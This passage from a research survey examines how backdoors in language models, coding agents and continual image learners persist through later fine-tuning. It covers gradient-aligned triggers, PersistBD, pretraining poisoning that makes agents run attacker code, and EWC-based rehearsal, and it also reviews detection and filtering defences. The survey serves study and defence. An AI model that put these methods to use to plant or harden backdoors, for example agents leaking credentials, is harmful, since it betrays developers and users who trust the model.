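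A plain trigger had a cosine of 0.20 and an optimized trigger had a cosine of 0.60. Both had an attack success rate of 100% at first. After the cleanup round, the plain trigger's rate was 70% and the optimized trigger's was still 100%. This fits the theory, but two triggers are too few to show that the higher cosine made the backdoor more persistent.

### What the theorem assumes

Cui and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between the two losses:

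|L_b − L_c| ≤ βη √(2 − 2 cos)

Here β is the fastest rate at which either loss can change, and η is the diameter of the region that contains the embeddings. The theorem assumes a finite β, bounded lengths for both gradients, and a transformer with linear or softmax activations. Raising the cosine from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the bound by 29%.

These assumptions are not enough to prove the bound. If the backdoor loss is always exactly 3 higher than the clean loss, the two gradients are identical and their cosine is 1, so the bound gives a gap of zero when the real gap is 3. The proof works only if the losses are also equal at some starting point and the gradients have equal length, which the cosine does not measure.

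A corollary deals with later training, which matters more for persistence. If fine-tuning changes the weights θ by δθ, and the length of that change is at most Δ, then

L_b(θ + δθ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos

G is the limit on the gradients' length, and υ is a positive constant that relates the weights to the embeddings. β must limit how quickly the gradient changes. The Δ² term is the damage that a large step can do in any direction, and the last term is the benefit of alignment. Under this bound, the backdoor loss cannot rise as long as Δ is at most 2υG cos/β. Tripling the cosine from 0.20 to 0.60 therefore triples the largest update that the backdoor is guaranteed to withstand.

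The proof takes δθ to be a step down the gradient of the clean sentiment task, so it applies to the cleanup round but not to training on mathematics or code. Cui and colleagues argue that the backdoor will survive training on those tasks too if the model remains good at sentiment. Even for the cleanup round, the plain trigger's result is hard to reconcile with the corollary. Its cosine is positive (0.20), so small clean steps should have helped it, but its ASR fell by 30 percentage points. Either the steps were too large or the alignment changed. The search computes the gradients before the attacker poisons the model, and they may be quite different afterwards.

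### Which triggers survived

The table gives the ASR at release and the persistence after each round. Where BadEdit's ASR rose, its persistence is above 100%, but Cui and colleagues report it as 100%.

| Attack | Model | ASR at release | Persistence after clean sentiment data | Persistence after mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| BadNet | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
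| BadNet | LLaMA3.2, 1B | 87% | 5% | 2% |
| BadNet-CE | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| BadNet-CE | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadNet-CE | LLaMA3.2, 1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| BadEdit | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 53% | 102% | 98% |
| BadEdit | LLaMA3.2, 1B | 49% | 108% | 112% |
| P-Trojan | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| P-Trojan | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
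| P-Trojan | LLaMA3.2, 1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan's lead over BadNet-CE is the most informative result because both attacks optimize their tokens and both worked perfectly at release. BadNet is a weaker comparison in the 1.5B model, where it worked on fewer than half the prompts at release.

BadEdit's high persistence may be an artefact. Cui and colleagues kept its original setup, whose target may not be the refusal. If the target is one of the two sentiment labels, a model without a backdoor would give that label to about half the triggered reviews. An ASR that stays near 50% would then show only that the model still classifies reviews.

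P-Trojan also survived some changes to the 1.5B model's training. Its ASR was 98% when users trained on mathematics and code before clean reviews. It stayed at 100% when the attacker poisoned GSM8K instead of SST-2, and when users fine-tuned the model on a five-class sentiment task.

Cui and colleagues do not report how often P-Trojan's trigger causes a refusal in an unpoisoned model. The search rewards alignment, not refusal, so the trigger is less likely than BadNet-CE's to be an adversarial pattern, but the control would have been easy to run. They also do not explain what a refusal has in common with labelling a film review, which makes it hard to predict which other tasks would preserve the backdoor.

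### Clean replay and freezing

Cui and colleagues repeated the training on mathematics and code with the 1.5B model, both with and without protection against forgetting. Replay mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 reviews into the new data, and FREEZE kept some of the weights fixed. The last row shows a model without a backdoor for comparison.

| Training on mathematics and code | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Code accuracy |
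|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no protection | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| All weights, clean replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |
| No backdoor, clean replay | – | 93.6% | 58.9% | 46.0% |

The first row is the control that the experiments on continual image learners lacked, and protection made a clear difference. The ASRs are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 test prompts. With that many prompts, a 33-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

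The replayed reviews did not contain the trigger, but P-Trojan was designed so that training on the backdoor and training on the clean task update the model in the same direction. Replay that maintains the model's performance on reviews therefore also maintains the backdoor.

FREEZE preserved the backdoor, but the model barely learned coding, one of the two new tasks. Its code accuracy was 9.8%, compared with about 46% for the other models, so few users who wanted a coding model would keep it. With replay, mathematics accuracy was 5 points lower than without protection and 18 points lower than in the model without a backdoor. A user who compared the replay model with the one without a backdoor might become suspicious, although the loss may be peculiar to this run, since mathematics accuracy was 58% when the rounds came in the opposite order.

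Replay did not protect every trigger. Cui and colleagues' appendix says they also used clean replay for the two larger models in the main comparison, where the plain triggers mostly stopped working. Some of these cases are uninformative because the cleanup round had destroyed the backdoor before replay began. BadNet in the 1.5B model, for example, was already at 0%. The best test is BadNet-CE in LLaMA3.2, whose ASR was still 77% after the cleanup but fell to 29% during the next round despite the replay. It might have fallen further without replay, but nobody tested that.

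The appendix mentions replay only for the two larger models, so P-Trojan apparently kept an ASR of 99% in the 0.5B model without it. Sentiment accuracy stayed at 91% in that model, but fell to 81% in the 1.5B model trained without replay. Perhaps replay matters only when the model would otherwise forget the task that the backdoor is tied to.

The comparison uses one small model and one trigger, and Cui and colleagues report no repeated runs. A fuller test would train models with plain and aligned triggers, each with and without replay, starting from the same attack success rate.

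### A detector catches the aligned trigger

Alignment makes the trigger durable but does not hide it. Cui and colleagues tested BadActs, a defence that looks for unusual activity inside the model, on the poisoned 1.5B model. It flagged 99% of the triggered prompts and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers consider the false alarms a serious limitation, and they are one when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, only about 1% of the flagged prompts contain it. An owner could still use the detector to choose prompts for closer inspection.

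### Coding agents with up to 30 billion weights

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied much larger models, which they turned into agents that fix software bugs. When an agent reads code containing the trigger, a comment, it uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. A developer unaware of the backdoor fine-tunes the model on successful repairs, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving new tasks.

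The table gives the ASR after each stage for a plain backdoor and for one that the attacker refined with PersistBD before release. The plain backdoor's ASR started at 100% in all three models.

| Model | Plain, after fine-tuning | Plain, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
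| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the plain backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the plain backdoor in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000, with a learning rate at most a hundredth as high. It therefore probably moved the weights much less, which may explain why it didn't remove the backdoor.

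More fine-tuning helped much only when the data were new. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model for another 3,100 steps on the same repairs, and the ASR fell from 20% to 17%. From nearly the same point, 3,100 steps on fresh examples lowered it to 2%. A model that has already fitted its training data gets only small gradients from them, which would leave the backdoor's weights almost unchanged. But the fresh examples were also failed repairs, so novelty may not fully explain the larger drop.

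These experiments include a more careful test of gradient alignment. Zhan and colleagues compute the gradients with respect to the model's weights, after the attacker has planted the backdoor, and define compatibility as

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

where G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl that of the clean loss. They also define a backdoor's strength, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to the attacker's output. They then made many variants of one backdoored model and compared those that differed mainly in one of the two properties. At similar compatibility, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. At similar strength, it generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

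C was negative for the plain backdoors in all three models, so clean training worked against them from the first step. This may explain why Cui and colleagues' plain trigger faded despite a positive cosine. The two measures differ in several ways, but a trigger that looks mildly aligned with clean training before poisoning could well be opposed to it afterwards.

PersistBD increases both properties. It trains the backdoored model to give the attacker's output more confidently. It also trains the model to do better on clean tasks when its weights are moved slightly further in the backdoor's direction, so that later clean training tends to push the model that way. C became positive in all three models, but it was barely above zero in the 3B model, which also had the smallest gain in attack success rate (ASR).

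Zhan and colleagues also tried P-Trojan on the 7B model. The ASR after fine-tuning was 52%, against 40% for the plain trigger. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the 12-point gap could be partly chance, and 52% is far below the near-perfect persistence in Cui and colleagues' small models. When they also refined the P-Trojan model with PersistBD, the ASR was 100%. Aligned triggers can work in a larger model, but choosing the tokens was not enough by itself.

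The results depend heavily on the data. The P-Trojan test used an earlier split, in which the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. With that split, the plain backdoor in the 3B model kept an ASR of 49% after fine-tuning, compared with 8% when the two used separate tasks. The 30B results are weak for a different reason: planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark problems the model could solve from 34% to 7%, and a developer would probably reject such a model before fine-tuning it.

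### Narrow and broad basins

A backdoor may also fade because it works only within a small region around the released weights. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) shifted the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts. They found that ordinary poisoning often leaves the backdoor loss in a narrow, steep-sided basin, so even a modest change in the weights can take the model out of it. Their attack, BAD-BOOM, uses Fisher information to find the directions to which the backdoor is most sensitive, then widens the basin along them. They report strong persistence in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights after fine-tuning on sentiment, mathematics and general instructions.

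This account is consistent with gradient alignment. In Cui and colleagues' corollary, a sharp basin means a large β, so even a short step can damage the backdoor. An attacker can make the backdoor last longer by lowering β or raising the cosine. The advantage of a broad basin is that it should protect the backdoor during training on any task, even one unrelated to the backdoor.

### A new backdoor on top of an old one

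Later training can itself plant a new backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted one backdoor in an agent with 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned it to respond to a different trigger in a different way. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the old trigger still worked but set off the new behaviour.

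That outcome shows that ASR is a limited measure of persistence. If an old trigger for deleting a file now makes the agent transfer money, the ASR for deletion is zero, but the model still responds to the trigger. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, later fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

An attacker can also publish poisoned text on the web and wait for developers to collect it for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models saw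 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents were scattered at random through the training data, so the experiment is also indirect evidence about persistence. The 13B model trained on 260 billion tokens, with about a billion clean tokens between one poisoned document and the next. If training on clean text quickly erased what a model had learned from each poisoned document, the largest model should have needed many more of them than the smaller models did. However, larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset some of the erasure.

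To test persistence directly, Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a single early measurement can be misleading. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

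In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test on a backdoor that makes an agent download and run the attacker's code. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train each model into an agent in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. In the most successful version, the trigger is a company's name in a file path, and the poisoned documents describe the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose instead of showing conversations in which an assistant follows it.

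For this version, the ASR of the 4B model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts runs the attacker's command. This is a sensible measure of danger for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but it makes a weak backdoor look strong, because an agent that obeyed the trigger in only 8% of attempts could score about 93%.

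The backdoor comes from the poisoned data. Models that Hu and colleagues pretrained on clean text never ran the command, with or without the trigger, and the poisoned models ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. But the attack success rates before and after clean fine-tuning do not give a persistence ratio. The rate was low at the end of pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, and it rose when clean fine-tuning taught the format. The victim's own training completes the backdoor, as it does in Jiang and colleagues' attack on image classifiers.

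Backdoor survival rose with model size, from 13.1% in the 0.6B model to 51.9% in the 1.7B model and 92.7% in the 4B model. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, survival was only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models. In Zhan and colleagues' agents, however, the plain backdoor did best in the middle-sized model, and Cui and colleagues' plain triggers did worse in their larger models than in the smallest. Hu and colleagues' larger models may simply have learned the rule better during pretraining, and Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors last longer. Comparing models of different sizes whose backdoors start out equally strong would show whether size itself helps a backdoor persist.

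## Attackers who use anti-forgetting penalties themselves

In most of the experiments so far, the model's owner chose the anti-forgetting method and the attacker had to work around it. An attacker who trains a model before releasing it can also use such a method. EWC keeps a network close to the weights it had when the penalty was set up. Its effect on a trigger should therefore depend on whether those weights already contained the backdoor and which images were used to compute the importance scores.

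### Rehearsing the victim's fine-tuning

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, treat the backdoor as one task and the victim's clean fine-tuning as the next. Their attacker controls the whole training process, releases an image classifier, and expects the user to fine-tune it on a small clean dataset. The attacker goes through both tasks in advance:

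1. Train the network on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, using an optimizer that looks for a flat region of the loss. Call the resulting weights θ₀.
2. Continue on a smaller set of clean images, in small steps, with an added term R against forgetting:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + R(θ₀, θ)

With EWC, R is the usual penalty anchored at θ₀. Pham and colleagues compute its Fisher information on the mixture from the first step. About a tenth of those images carry the trigger, so the penalty also covers the backdoor. They also tried A-GEM with a buffer of 512 images from the same mixture, which would include about 50 poisoned images if drawn at random. A third option, logit anchoring, uses only clean images and keeps the network's raw scores on them close to their values at θ₀.

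### Why a flat region should help

The loss is flat around a set of weights if it changes little when they move a short distance in any direction. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for such a region by minimizing the highest loss within a small distance r:

min_θ max_(‖ε‖ ≤ r) L(θ + ε)

Let L₀ be the loss on the mixture. Its gradient is close to zero at θ₀, so for a small move d, to second order,

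L₀(θ₀ + d) − L₀(θ₀) ≤ ½ λ_max ‖d‖²

where λ_max is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. If λ_max is 10, a move of length 0.5 can raise the loss by 1.25. If λ_max is 0.4, the same move can raise it by only 0.05. BAD-BOOM's broad basins rest on the same idea.

The clean rehearsal should also reduce how far the victim's fine-tuning moves the weights, because the network already fits clean images of this kind and the gradients therefore start small. Pham and colleagues found that gradients early in fine-tuning were much larger in ordinary backdoored networks than in theirs. They also tested networks along the straight line from the released weights to the fine-tuned ones. The ASR fell to almost zero along the line for an ordinary backdoor but hardly changed for theirs.

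The inequality is weaker than it looks, because L₀ is an average over the mixture. If L₀ rises by 0.1 and the poisoned tenth of the images accounts for the whole rise, the average loss on those images rises by 1.0, enough to cut the probability of the attacker's label from nearly 100% to 37%. Pham and colleagues also apply the inequality to the victim's fine-tuning, which starts from the weights after the second step. The gradient of L₀ may not be zero at those weights, because the second step trained on clean images.

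### Separating the penalty from flatness

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of a small patch trigger in a ResNet-18 after four kinds of fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network, then uses the copy to guide the original. FT-SAM, from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), fine-tunes with SAM. Every network had an ASR above 99% when the attacker released it.

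| Attacker's training | SAM in the attack | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 14% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 29% | 3% | 1% | 100% |
| Two steps, no added term | No | 94% | 23% | 42% | 3% |
| Two steps, EWC | No | 96% | 41% | 80% | 6% |
| Two steps, A-GEM | No | 98% | 51% | 74% | 14% |
| Two steps, logit anchoring | No | 100% | 86% | 58% | 9% |
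| Two steps, no added term | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two steps, EWC | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without SAM, EWC raised the ASR under all four kinds of fine-tuning, but FT-SAM still removed nearly all of the backdoor. SAM alone was enough only against FT-SAM. Rehearsal and SAM together gave an ASR of 100% in every case, so EWC could not raise it further.

The effect of EWC is easier to see on a harder dataset. Pham and colleagues tested three triggers against the same four kinds of fine-tuning on ImageNet-10, a set of about 10,000 training photographs. Adding EWC to rehearsal and SAM raised the ASR in all twelve tests, from an average of 67% to 78%. These tests are a poor model of real use, though. The victim had only about 500 images, and fine-tuning cut the accuracy of the ordinary backdoored networks from about 90% to between 37% and 75%, which few users would accept.

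Logit anchoring never uses the trigger, yet at the higher learning rate it preserved the backdoor twice as well as EWC did, which is hard to square with any simple explanation of why the penalties help. Even without an added term, the ASR was still almost 100% after the second step, and none of the terms applies when the victim fine-tunes. The benefit must come from where the second step leaves the weights, perhaps because each term keeps them closer to θ₀, but Pham and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved.

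### A rehearsal that would have erased the trigger

In another test, the penalty preserved the backdoor during clean training that would otherwise have largely removed it. Pham and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate ten times higher in the second step. Without a penalty, the ASR fell from 100% to 7% by the end of that step. With EWC, it was 82% at the same point and still 80% after the victim's fine-tuning.

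This is the most direct evidence so far that EWC can protect a backdoor, because both networks started from the same weights and trained on the same clean images, and only one had the penalty. The experiment also resembles the case of an owner who unknowingly computes the Fisher information on poisoned data and then trains on clean data.

Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85% when EWC protected the backdoor, and to 90% without EWC. The larger drop is odd, since most of the images used to compute the Fisher information were clean. It is also unclear whether the poisoned images in that calculation mattered, because Pham and colleagues did not try a penalty computed on clean images alone, which might have protected the backdoor too.

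The attack also worked at low poison ratios. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was at least 99.8% after fine-tuning. In some settings, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 200 passes and the ASR stayed at 100%. But the victim's images always came from the same dataset as the attacker's, with no drift and no new classes. The flat backdoor still needs to be tested on unfamiliar data, like the fresh examples that removed most of the remaining backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

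### When the clean model is the old task

EWC can also work against the attacker. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) plant a backdoor in a clean, fully trained network using only 640 CIFAR-10 images. To keep the network's predictions on clean images the same, they anchor the penalty at the clean weights. The backdoor is now the new task, so EWC makes it harder to learn. The ASR was 95.2% with EWC and 97.6% without, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Logit anchoring, which the paper introduces, did better than EWC on both measures, with an ASR of 97.3% and a clean accuracy of 94.4%, close to the clean network's 94.7%.

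Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the False Trade-off*, take the same approach to a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They retrain its text encoder so that prompts with the trigger produce the representation of a target phrase. They anchor EWC at the weights of a frozen clean copy and compute the Fisher information on 512 clean prompts, which don't contain the trigger, so the penalty is meant to protect the model's ordinary abilities.

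They argue that a fixed penalty is too blunt, because it stays the same whether the model is forgetting its old abilities or failing to learn the trigger. Their adaptive version sets the strength by

λ = λ₀ [1 + α tanh(ratio − 1)]

within fixed limits, where the ratio is the loss on clean prompts divided by the backdoor loss, smoothed over recent steps. The penalty tightens when the clean loss is the larger and loosens when the backdoor is lagging.

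The main test used two models, one adapted to anime and the other to photorealistic styles with LoRA, a small set of added weights. The backdoor's ASR was zero with the fixed penalty and 100% with adaptive EWC. LwF, which trains a model to match the clean model's outputs, also gave 100% and changed the outputs for clean prompts about as little. In the anime model, the similarity of these outputs to the clean model's was 0.949 with LwF and 0.954 with adaptive EWC. In the photorealistic model, LwF scored slightly higher.

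The zero should be read with caution. These tests count an attack as successful only if the output's cosine similarity to the target is at least 0.995, so near misses count as failures. With the published settings, the adaptive penalty never falls below about 56% of the fixed one, which is a small difference to explain why one fails completely and the other succeeds completely. The fixed version also used a different measure of drift on clean prompts. Lu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the unadapted model, with lookalike characters as the trigger. The new measure alone raised clean similarity from 0.82 to 0.97, and adapting the penalty's strength brought no further gain.

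Their formula for importance has a deeper problem. It squares the gradient of the mismatch between the retrained model and the clean copy, evaluated at the clean copy's own weights. At those weights the two models are identical and the mismatch is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero. The formula as written therefore makes every importance score zero, which removes the penalty. The code may compute something else, but the published formula gives no reason why a fixed penalty would suppress the trigger.

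Lu and colleagues adapted the models, then planted the backdoor and tested them immediately, with no later training by a user. Their 100% success rate is therefore for a newly planted backdoor and does not measure persistence.

### Imitating the importance scores of a clean task

An attacker can try to make the owner's penalty protect the backdoor instead of adding a separate one. Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, attack a detector that classifies traffic from networked devices as normal or anomalous. The detector's owner trains it with SI. The attacker controls a few of the devices that supply training data and uses an autoencoder to add the trigger to some of the normal traffic. The attacker trains the autoencoder so that triggered traffic moves the detector's weights along the same path as clean normal traffic.

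If SI then marks the same weights as important for both kinds of traffic, protecting the normal class also protects the backdoor. The attacker later adds the trigger to anomalous traffic so that the detector classifies it as normal.

The idea is reasonable, but there is very little evidence for it. Salish and Kuniyilh tested one small network on one dataset with two classes. They report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.7 when 20% of the normal training traffic carried the trigger. If every test example was triggered anomalous traffic, that corresponds to an attack success rate of about 54% or 46%, depending on which class they counted as correct. Some of this effect may not come from a backdoor, because an autoencoder trained on normal traffic could make anomalous traffic look normal to any detector. They did not test the trigger on a clean detector.

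They also report no ASR after later tasks, no comparison with an ordinary trigger and no run without SI. They argue that methods against forgetting strengthen the backdoor over time, but they don't measure this. The clean results are also hard to interpret. The detector's F1 score on clean traffic was 0.94 without poison, 0.87 with 5% poison and either 0.93 or 0.91 with 20%, because the table and the text disagree.

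*BadGCL* tests a related idea on graphs much more thoroughly. Li and colleagues shape the trigger so that its gradient g_bd resembles the gradient g₀ of the whole clean first task more than it resembles gradients g₁ to g_R from random parts of the clean data. With s for cosine similarity and τ for a temperature, they minimize

−log [exp(s(g_bd, g₀)/τ) / Σᵣ exp(s(g_bd, gᵣ)/τ)]

where the sum includes g₀. One of their victims used a regularization method and learned 34 clean tasks after the poisoned one, in the task-incremental setting. The ASR ended at 98%, compared with 47% to 54% for eight ordinary graph triggers and 85% for an adapted version of P-Trojan. On another dataset, with a replay method, persistence was weak when they left the term out.

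Matching the clean task's gradient seems to help a trigger last. It remains unclear whether the owner's anti-forgetting method preserves the trigger, because every victim used one. The clean gradient is also an unreliable target, because Li and colleagues compute it after the reference model has finished learning the task, when the gradient should be close to zero.

### With and without the trigger in view

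A defender can use the same penalty while removing a backdoor. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a backdoored network with an EWC penalty. Like Pham and colleagues' penalty, it is anchored at the backdoored weights, but its Fisher information is computed on a small set of clean images. The method also adds a term that flattens the loss. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of a BadNets patch fell from 100% to 1.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 89.3%.

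The flattening term is meant to remove the backdoor, and the penalty to preserve accuracy. Karim and colleagues found that ordinary backdoored networks sit in sharper regions of the loss than clean ones, so they expect flattening to work. They did not test it on a backdoor that was already in a flat region. Still, their result shows that anchoring a network at backdoored weights does not necessarily keep the trigger working when the importance scores come from clean images. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that the training a defender uses to remove a backdoor should align with the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean one.

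An owner who doesn't know about the attack could also protect the backdoor with an anti-forgetting penalty, to a degree that depends on the data used to compute it. If that data includes the poisoned images, the owner unknowingly repeats Pham and colleagues' second step. The owner's penalty also lasts longer, because it applies during every later task, while the attacker's ends when the model is released. An owner who downloads the model and has only clean data computes a penalty closer to Karim and colleagues', which protects the trigger only where it shares weights with the ordinary task.

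No experiment here compares the two cases directly. A direct test would train three copies of one backdoored network on the same new tasks, one with no penalty, one with a penalty computed from clean images, and one with a penalty computed from the poisoned mixture. The theory predicts that the poisoned-mixture penalty would preserve the trigger best, but logit anchoring did well without using any triggered images, so the advantage over a clean-image penalty may be smaller than the formula suggests.

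## Detecting and removing backdoors in a model that keeps learning

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for a finished model, which the owner inspects once, repairs with clean data and then deploys. An owner who keeps training the model has to repeat the inspection after every update, because any new batch of data could contain poisoned examples. Each inspection can also raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a clean model 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 15 updates is 54%.

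The owner may also no longer have the data from earlier tasks, and so cannot search it for a trigger or use it to restore skills that a repair has damaged. Fine-tuning on clean data from the latest task can make the model forget older tasks along with the backdoor.

Fine-Pruning, which removes idle neurons, has a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that pruning after every update would gradually degrade the model, though they did not measure by how much. If each round removed 10% of the remaining neurons, only 21% would be left after 15 rounds. Neurons used only for an old task may also be as inactive on the latest images as neurons that respond only to the trigger.

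The learning-rate schedule that Li and colleagues used to speed up forgetting needs neither a detector nor old data. But their models had the same ten classes throughout, so the tests do not show how the schedule would affect older tasks that have their own classes.

### Detectors miss half-forgotten backdoors

Li and colleagues tested two detectors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, on CIFAR-10 models that were backdoored during initial training. Both search for a class that the model can be made to predict with an unusually small change to the images. Both report an anomaly index, and an index above 2 counts as detecting a backdoor. The table gives averages over five models.

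| Model | Neural Cleanse, before updates | Neural Cleanse, after one clean update | TABOR, before updates | TABOR, after one clean update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.52 | – | 1.84 | – |
| BadNets patch | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Blend | 3.35 | 1.52 | 3.11 | 2.12 |
| WaNet | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.45 |

Both detectors caught all three backdoors at first. After one clean update, only TABOR still caught one of them, the Blend trigger.

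The likely reason is that the search accepts a change only if it works on 99% of images. If the real trigger now works on 80%, the search has to enlarge it to reach 99%, and the enlarged trigger may be no smaller than the change found for any other class. The missed backdoors were probably still dangerous, since a similar patch in the 2022 experiments kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% for three updates on average.

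Lowering the 99% threshold too far caused false alarms. Clean models had an average index of 2.27 with Neural Cleanse at a threshold of 50%, and 3.31 with TABOR at 25%. A threshold of 75% worked better. The index for clean models stayed below 2, and both detectors caught the patch and Blend but missed WaNet.

Li and colleagues conclude that lower thresholds do not work, but they tested them only on models that had not yet been updated, so nobody knows whether a 75% threshold would have caught the half-forgotten backdoors. The averages are also erratic. As the threshold fell from 99% to 25%, TABOR's average index for clean models went from 1.84 to 1.90, then 1.34, then 3.31.

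### Searching each task's data

An owner can avoid the problem of faded backdoors by searching the training data while the trigger is still fresh. Zhong and colleagues suggest doing this after every task with activation clustering, an existing method that needs no trusted data:

1. Group the task's training images by the class the model predicts for them.
2. Record how the second-to-last hidden layer responds to each image, and reduce each response to two numbers.
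3. Split each group into two clusters.
4. Look for a group whose clusters are clearly separate and in which one cluster is about as large as the expected number of poisoned images.
5. Correct the labels in that cluster and fine-tune the model on them.

The method works because the model labels a real 0 as 0 by its shape and a patched 7 as 0 by its patch, so the hidden layer responds differently to the two images.

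Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a network trained with deep generative replay (DGR), after poisoning the last of ten Permuted MNIST tasks with 3,000 images labelled 0. Predicted class 0 had the clearest split. One of its clusters held 3,021 images, 2,896 of them poisoned, so the method found 96.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 125 clean ones. The cluster's average image showed the checkerboard.

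It missed 104 poisoned images, and 60 were enough to harm every learner in the same study. Training on the 2,896 corrected images should outweigh their effect, but Zhong and colleagues do not report how well the trigger worked after the repair.

The test was also easy because a third of the images labelled 0 were poisoned, given that MNIST has about 6,000 genuine 0s. With 60 poisoned images, the share would be 1%, and a two-way split might separate round 0s from narrow ones instead. The size check in step 4 also depends on the poison ratio, which an owner would have to guess.

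Low poisoning ratios may be the hardest case for another reason, which is that the triggered images may not form their own cluster, as Min and colleagues' maps of features suggest. Low ratios also produced some of the most durable backdoors under ordinary fine-tuning, so clustering may miss some of the longest-lasting backdoors.

### Filtering the data and adding a new expert for each task

Lin and colleagues designed a defence specifically for continual learning. They assume that an attacker has altered a small share of the images in every task, 5% in the main experiments. The owner cannot go back to earlier images but knows which classes the current task should contain.

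The model uses a large image network, pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay frozen. For each task the owner adds an "expert", a small extra layer and a classifier, and freezes it when the task ends. Later tasks cannot overwrite a frozen expert, so any backdoor it has learned is permanent. The owner therefore has to filter out poisoned data before training.

The filter uses the frozen network's features to split the images of each class into two clusters. Images that share a trigger should resemble one another, so the owner keeps the more spread-out cluster and sets the tighter one aside. Because a clean class can also fall into two groups, the owner keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of it and the class is not unusually large. The owner immediately sets aside images whose labels do not belong to the current task.

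The owner then tries to recover the images set aside, since many are clean and the rest are useful once they have the right label. After training the new expert on the filtered images, the owner relabels each remaining image with the answer of whichever expert is most confident. The image returns to the training set if

1 − cos(∇, ∇′) < λ

where ∇ is the gradient of the loss on the image with respect to the classifier weights for its new label, ∇′ is the same gradient for the average image of that class, and λ is a threshold of about 0.4 or 0.5. Training on a patched image with its correct label teaches the expert to ignore the patch.

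The gradients add less than they seem to. For these weights, ∇ = (p − 1)h, where p is the probability of the new label and h is the list of features that enters the classifier. The factor p − 1 is negative for both gradients, and the cosine ignores length, so

cos(∇, ∇′) = cos(h, h′)

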